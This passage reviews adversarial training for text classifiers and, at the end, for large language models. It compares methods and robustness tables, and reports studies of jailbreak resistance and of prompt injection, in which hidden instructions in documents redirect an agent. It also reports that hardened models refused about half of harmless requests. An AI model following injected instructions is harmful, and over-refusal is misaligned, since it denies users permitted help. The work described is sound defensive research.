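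FAT's ball is also very small. If a perturbation of length 0.2 is spread evenly over an IMDB review of 268 words, each word moves by about 0.012, far less than the typical distance between neighbouring tokens in BERT-tiny. The ball therefore almost certainly doesn't contain the attacker's replacement words. The training may instead make the classifier's output change more slowly around each text, and some of this effect may extend beyond the ball.

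### The objection from SemRoDe

Formento and colleagues object that word swaps often move a text outside the ball, and making the perturbations larger doesn't fix this. When they ran FreeLB++ with very large steps, the embeddings reached other tokens, but the resulting text could be nonsense. For example, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" became "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". The classifier became less robust when they trained it with so many steps that tokens often changed.

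Their own method, SemRoDe, starts from real word swaps. It runs an attack such as TextFooler on 10% of the training texts, then trains the classifier to represent the original and altered texts in similar ways. The loss is

L = L_base + λ · D(H, H′)

where L_base is the ordinary loss on the original texts. H and H′ are the sets of summary vectors that the classifier computes for the original and altered texts, λ is a weight, and D measures how far apart the two sets are. The best results came from a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which transforms the vectors and compares the averages of the two sets. It compares the sets as a whole, without matching each altered text to its original.

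These are the accuracies of BERT on the short film reviews in MR:

| Training | Unaltered | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% |
| TextFooler's examples added to the data | 85.6% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler's examples | 85.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% |
| SemRoDe with PWWS's examples | 86.0% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

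SemRoDe clearly beats FreeLB++, but this doesn't establish that real words are better training material than embedding perturbations. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data without the penalty D produced a slightly worse classifier than ordinary training, so the penalty seems to matter at least as much as the real words. A direct test would use the same penalty with embedding perturbations instead of real words.

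Training on one attack's synonyms can also protect against another's. In the table, a classifier trained on swaps from PWWS, which uses WordNet, resisted TextFooler almost as well as one trained on TextFooler's own swaps. The two attacks get their candidates from different sources, which share few replacements for any given word.

SemRoDe also trained faster than FreeLB++. It took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to generate the altered texts, while FreeLB++ took nearly 13 times as long.

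### Whether the two sets of results are comparable

FAT's accuracy of 70.8% and SemRoDe's of 39.0% come from different tests, so they don't show that FAT is the better defence. In testing SemRoDe, Formento and colleagues let attacks change at most 30% of the words, required a sentence similarity of 0.84 and limited the number of queries. Yang, Liu and He tested FAT with the default settings of the TextAttack library, and TextFooler normally has no cap on the share of words it changes. The film reviews in the FAT experiments were also about ten times as long as the MR reviews used for SemRoDe.

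The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. The five-step method in the FAT comparison is close to FreeLB++, since both take several large steps without shrinking the perturbation back into a small ball. Against TextFooler on film reviews, the five-step method gained 1.8 points in the FAT comparison, and FreeLB++ gained 2.6 in the SemRoDe comparison. The papers mainly disagree about whether one-step training over more epochs does much better, but the SemRoDe comparison doesn't include FAT. Multi-step training gained more on other datasets, with 17 points on AG News and 23 on QNLI.

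### Training on actual swaps

Ivgi and Berant provide a fairer comparison of embedding perturbations and real words, because they tested every classifier with the same two attacks and the same strict synonym list. They compared FreeLB with three ways of adding real swaps to the training data:

- **Random swaps.** Add 12 randomly altered versions of each text, without running the classifier.
- **Offline attack.** Attack a finished classifier once, add the resulting texts to the data, and train a new classifier.
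- **Online attack.** Attack the current classifier at every training step, so that the examples keep up with its changing weaknesses. Half of each batch consists of altered texts.

The last two methods use their own attack. The table gives the share of texts that each classifier still labelled correctly after both test attacks. The last column gives training time on IMDB relative to ordinary training.

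| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8 |
| Random swaps | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5 |
| Offline attack | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60 |
| Online attack | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271 |

FreeLB achieved 56% of the online attack's gain on IMDB and about a third of it on the other two datasets. Ivgi and Berant describe attacks on real text as dramatically better than FreeLB. This is true of the online attack, but on IMDB FreeLB beat both random swaps and the offline attack with a small fraction of the computation. Training on embedding perturbations therefore protected against real word swaps in these experiments, although the classifier never saw a swapped word during training.

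The improvement on IMDB is also much larger than what the multi-step methods achieved against TextFooler on film reviews. One possible reason is the stricter synonym list, which leaves out many of the more drastic replacements. But all the training on real swaps used the same list as the tests, so these results don't show how well such training would protect against an attacker who uses other synonyms.

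### Using gradients to find the swaps

The online attack is slow because it runs the classifier on many altered versions of every text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, use the first-order score instead. For each word, they consider only synonyms within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted embedding space and pick the one with the highest score. They then make the highest-scoring swap in the whole text, compute a new gradient and repeat, changing at most a quarter of the words.

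This uses gradients in the embedding space, as FreeLB does, but every step ends at a real word. Altering 200 news items to mislead a convolutional network took 8 seconds, compared with 122 for PWWS. The method is therefore fast enough to run throughout training. The training loss is

½ L(x) + ½ L(x′) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

where x′ is the altered text and F gives the raw scores for all labels. The last term penalises any difference between the scores for the two versions. Without it, the convolutional network's accuracy on AG News under PWWS was 77.0%, and with it 88.0%. SemRoDe's penalty has a similar purpose, although it compares whole sets of texts.

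The network's 88.0% accuracy under attack is almost the same as its accuracy without an attack. But the experiments used small convolutional and recurrent networks and only 200 texts per dataset. Yang, Liu and He also point to earlier experiments in which synonym-based defences lost much of their effect when the attacker used a different synonym list.

### SP-Defense

Xu and colleagues developed SP-Defense against attacks that change a single word. In half of each training batch, the method replaces one word in each text with the token from the whole vocabulary that has the most damaging first-order score. For the other half, it randomly chooses to keep the original text, put a random word in a random position, or insert a word that occurs at least 2.7 times as often with some other label. The last option also covers words that are not in BERT's vocabulary.

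The table shows how often SP-Attack, which changes one word, succeeded before and after this training. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 33.7% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| MR | 93.5% | 61.8% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 68.8% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 94.2% | 68.4% |

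SP-Defense worked best on AG News and failed for DistilBERT on MR. Before training, the attack succeeded unusually rarely on that classifier, compared with more than 80% of the time in the other seven cases. Two other kinds of training made the classifier more vulnerable, with attack success rates of 88.8% and 92.2%. SP-Defense did raise the classifier's robustness ρ on test texts from 72.7% to 79.6%, but an attack needs only one damaging word per text.

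Much of the improvement applies only to texts used in training. For BERT on MR, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts. The training also helped against three other attacks, which change several words. Across both classifiers and all four datasets, their success rates fell in 20 of 24 cases.

SP-Defense may also teach a classifier to ignore words that reverse a text's meaning. It keeps the original label whatever the new word is, so if "terrible" replaces "great" in a short review, the classifier learns to keep calling the review positive. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by at most 1.3 points, but these texts don't test whether the classifier still reacts when a single word reverses the meaning.

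### Certificates and their false alarms

All the results so far come from attacks, which give only an upper limit on robustness because a better search might succeed where these failed. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that the label stays the same throughout a region that contains all permitted words.

In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues trained text classifiers this way with interval bound propagation. Starting from the range of each embedding entry among the permitted words, the method computes bounds for each layer in turn. If each input xⱼ to a weighted sum Σ wⱼxⱼ + b lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lower bound is

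Σ wⱼlⱼ over the positive weights + Σ wⱼuⱼ over the negative weights + b

and swapping l and u gives the upper bound. At the last layer, the certificate holds if the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label. Training reduces the loss computed from these worst-case scores, so it looks for weights that the method can certify.

Certification covers every combination of swaps in a single calculation, even if there are millions. But it can fail when no real word swap would change the label, for instance because the label changes at a point in the region that matches no word.

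The bounds can also be wider than the range of values the network produces. Suppose an embedding entry x lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for all permitted words. One unit of the network computes a = x, another computes b = 2 − x, and the score is a + b. The score is 2 for every value of x. But interval bounds treat the two units separately, and each lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the method can prove only that the score lies between 1.6 and 2.4. If the label changes when the score falls below 1.8, the method cannot certify the prediction, even though changing x has no effect on the score.

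This error can grow with every layer, which Ivgi and Berant say makes the bounds too loose to be practical for transformers such as BERT.

Certified training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered text. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own gradient-based training. The table gives accuracy on the full test set, and then accuracy under the PWWS attack on 200 texts. Yahoo Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

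| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Certified training | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, convolutional | 92.3% / 37.5% | 89.4% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.0% |
| AG News, recurrent | 92.6% / 30.0% | 86.3% / 79.5% | 92.0% / 88.0% |
| Yahoo Answers, convolutional | 72.3% / 5.5% | 64.2% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 62.5% |
| Yahoo Answers, recurrent | 75.1% / 12.5% | 51.2% / 30.0% | 74.2% / 68.5% |

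Certified training made convolutional networks nearly as robust as gradient-based training did. It did much worse on recurrent networks, where Wang and colleagues report that it hardly converged. The comparison leaves out certified training's main advantage over gradient-based training, which is a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot developers also perturb embeddings to train models to refuse harmful requests even when someone has altered the prompt. Generating altered text during training often takes too much compute for large models, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), so many methods perturb the embeddings instead. The attacks in these studies don't swap synonyms, but they raise the similar question of whether training on vectors that match no text protects a model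 from inputs made of real tokens.

*MixAT* (2025) provides the clearest measurements. In the table, "attack success" is the share of 40 harmful requests that the model complied with because of a token-level attack. "Harmless requests answered" is the share the model answered of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal. "After" means after training on embedding perturbations.

| Model | Attack success, before | After | Harmless requests answered, before | After |
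|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.0% | 12.5% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | 7.5% | 98.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.0% | 12.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% |

Training on embedding perturbations also protected the models well against attacks that use real tokens, but the models refused about half of the harmless requests. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than three points.

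The protection was also narrow. Between 67.5% and 92.5% of requests were still vulnerable to at least one of several attacks, including ones that reworded the request. The paper's own method, which perturbs the embeddings of reworded requests as well as the originals, cut this to 25% or less. But the models still refused many harmless requests, and three of the four answered fewer than half.

The paper also reports that the token-level attack succeeded 52.5% to 80% of the time when training used only reworded requests, and 5% to 22.5% of the time when embedding perturbations were added. The perturbations therefore account for most of the protection against token-level changes, even though they don't correspond to any tokens.

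In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study simplified transformers that learn to fit linear relationships, and prove an upper bound on the model's error on altered inputs. Training with larger embedding perturbations lowers this bound. The bound also depends on how much the embedding step stretches the inputs, which makes sense because with more stretching, an input change of a given size is more likely to fall outside the ball of perturbations used in training.

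The proof does not settle the question for text, because its inputs are vectors that can change by any small amount, so it doesn't account for the gap between a perturbed embedding and the nearest word. A smaller upper bound on the error also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Fu and Wang used the result to improve training by adding a penalty that makes the stretching more even across directions. On six language models, this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

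In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested in *SecPO* whether embedding perturbations help a model ignore such instructions. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B followed the hidden instructions 98.1% of the time. Training on fixed, written examples reduced this to 1.8%. Six versions that added optimised embeddings to the written examples reduced it to between 2.2% and 7.0%, so none did better than the written examples alone. Since all six included written examples, their protection may owe little to the embeddings.

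Searching longer for damaging embeddings made the trained model safer but less useful. In the worst case, doubling the number of search steps lowered the attack's success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. Chen and colleagues therefore used text attacks for the rest of their work. After training with a new loss on examples found by searching over text, Llama followed the hidden instructions in 12.3% of cases when an attacker had 800 attempts, down from 100% before training. Its MMLU-Pro score barely changed, from 46.5% to 46.3%.
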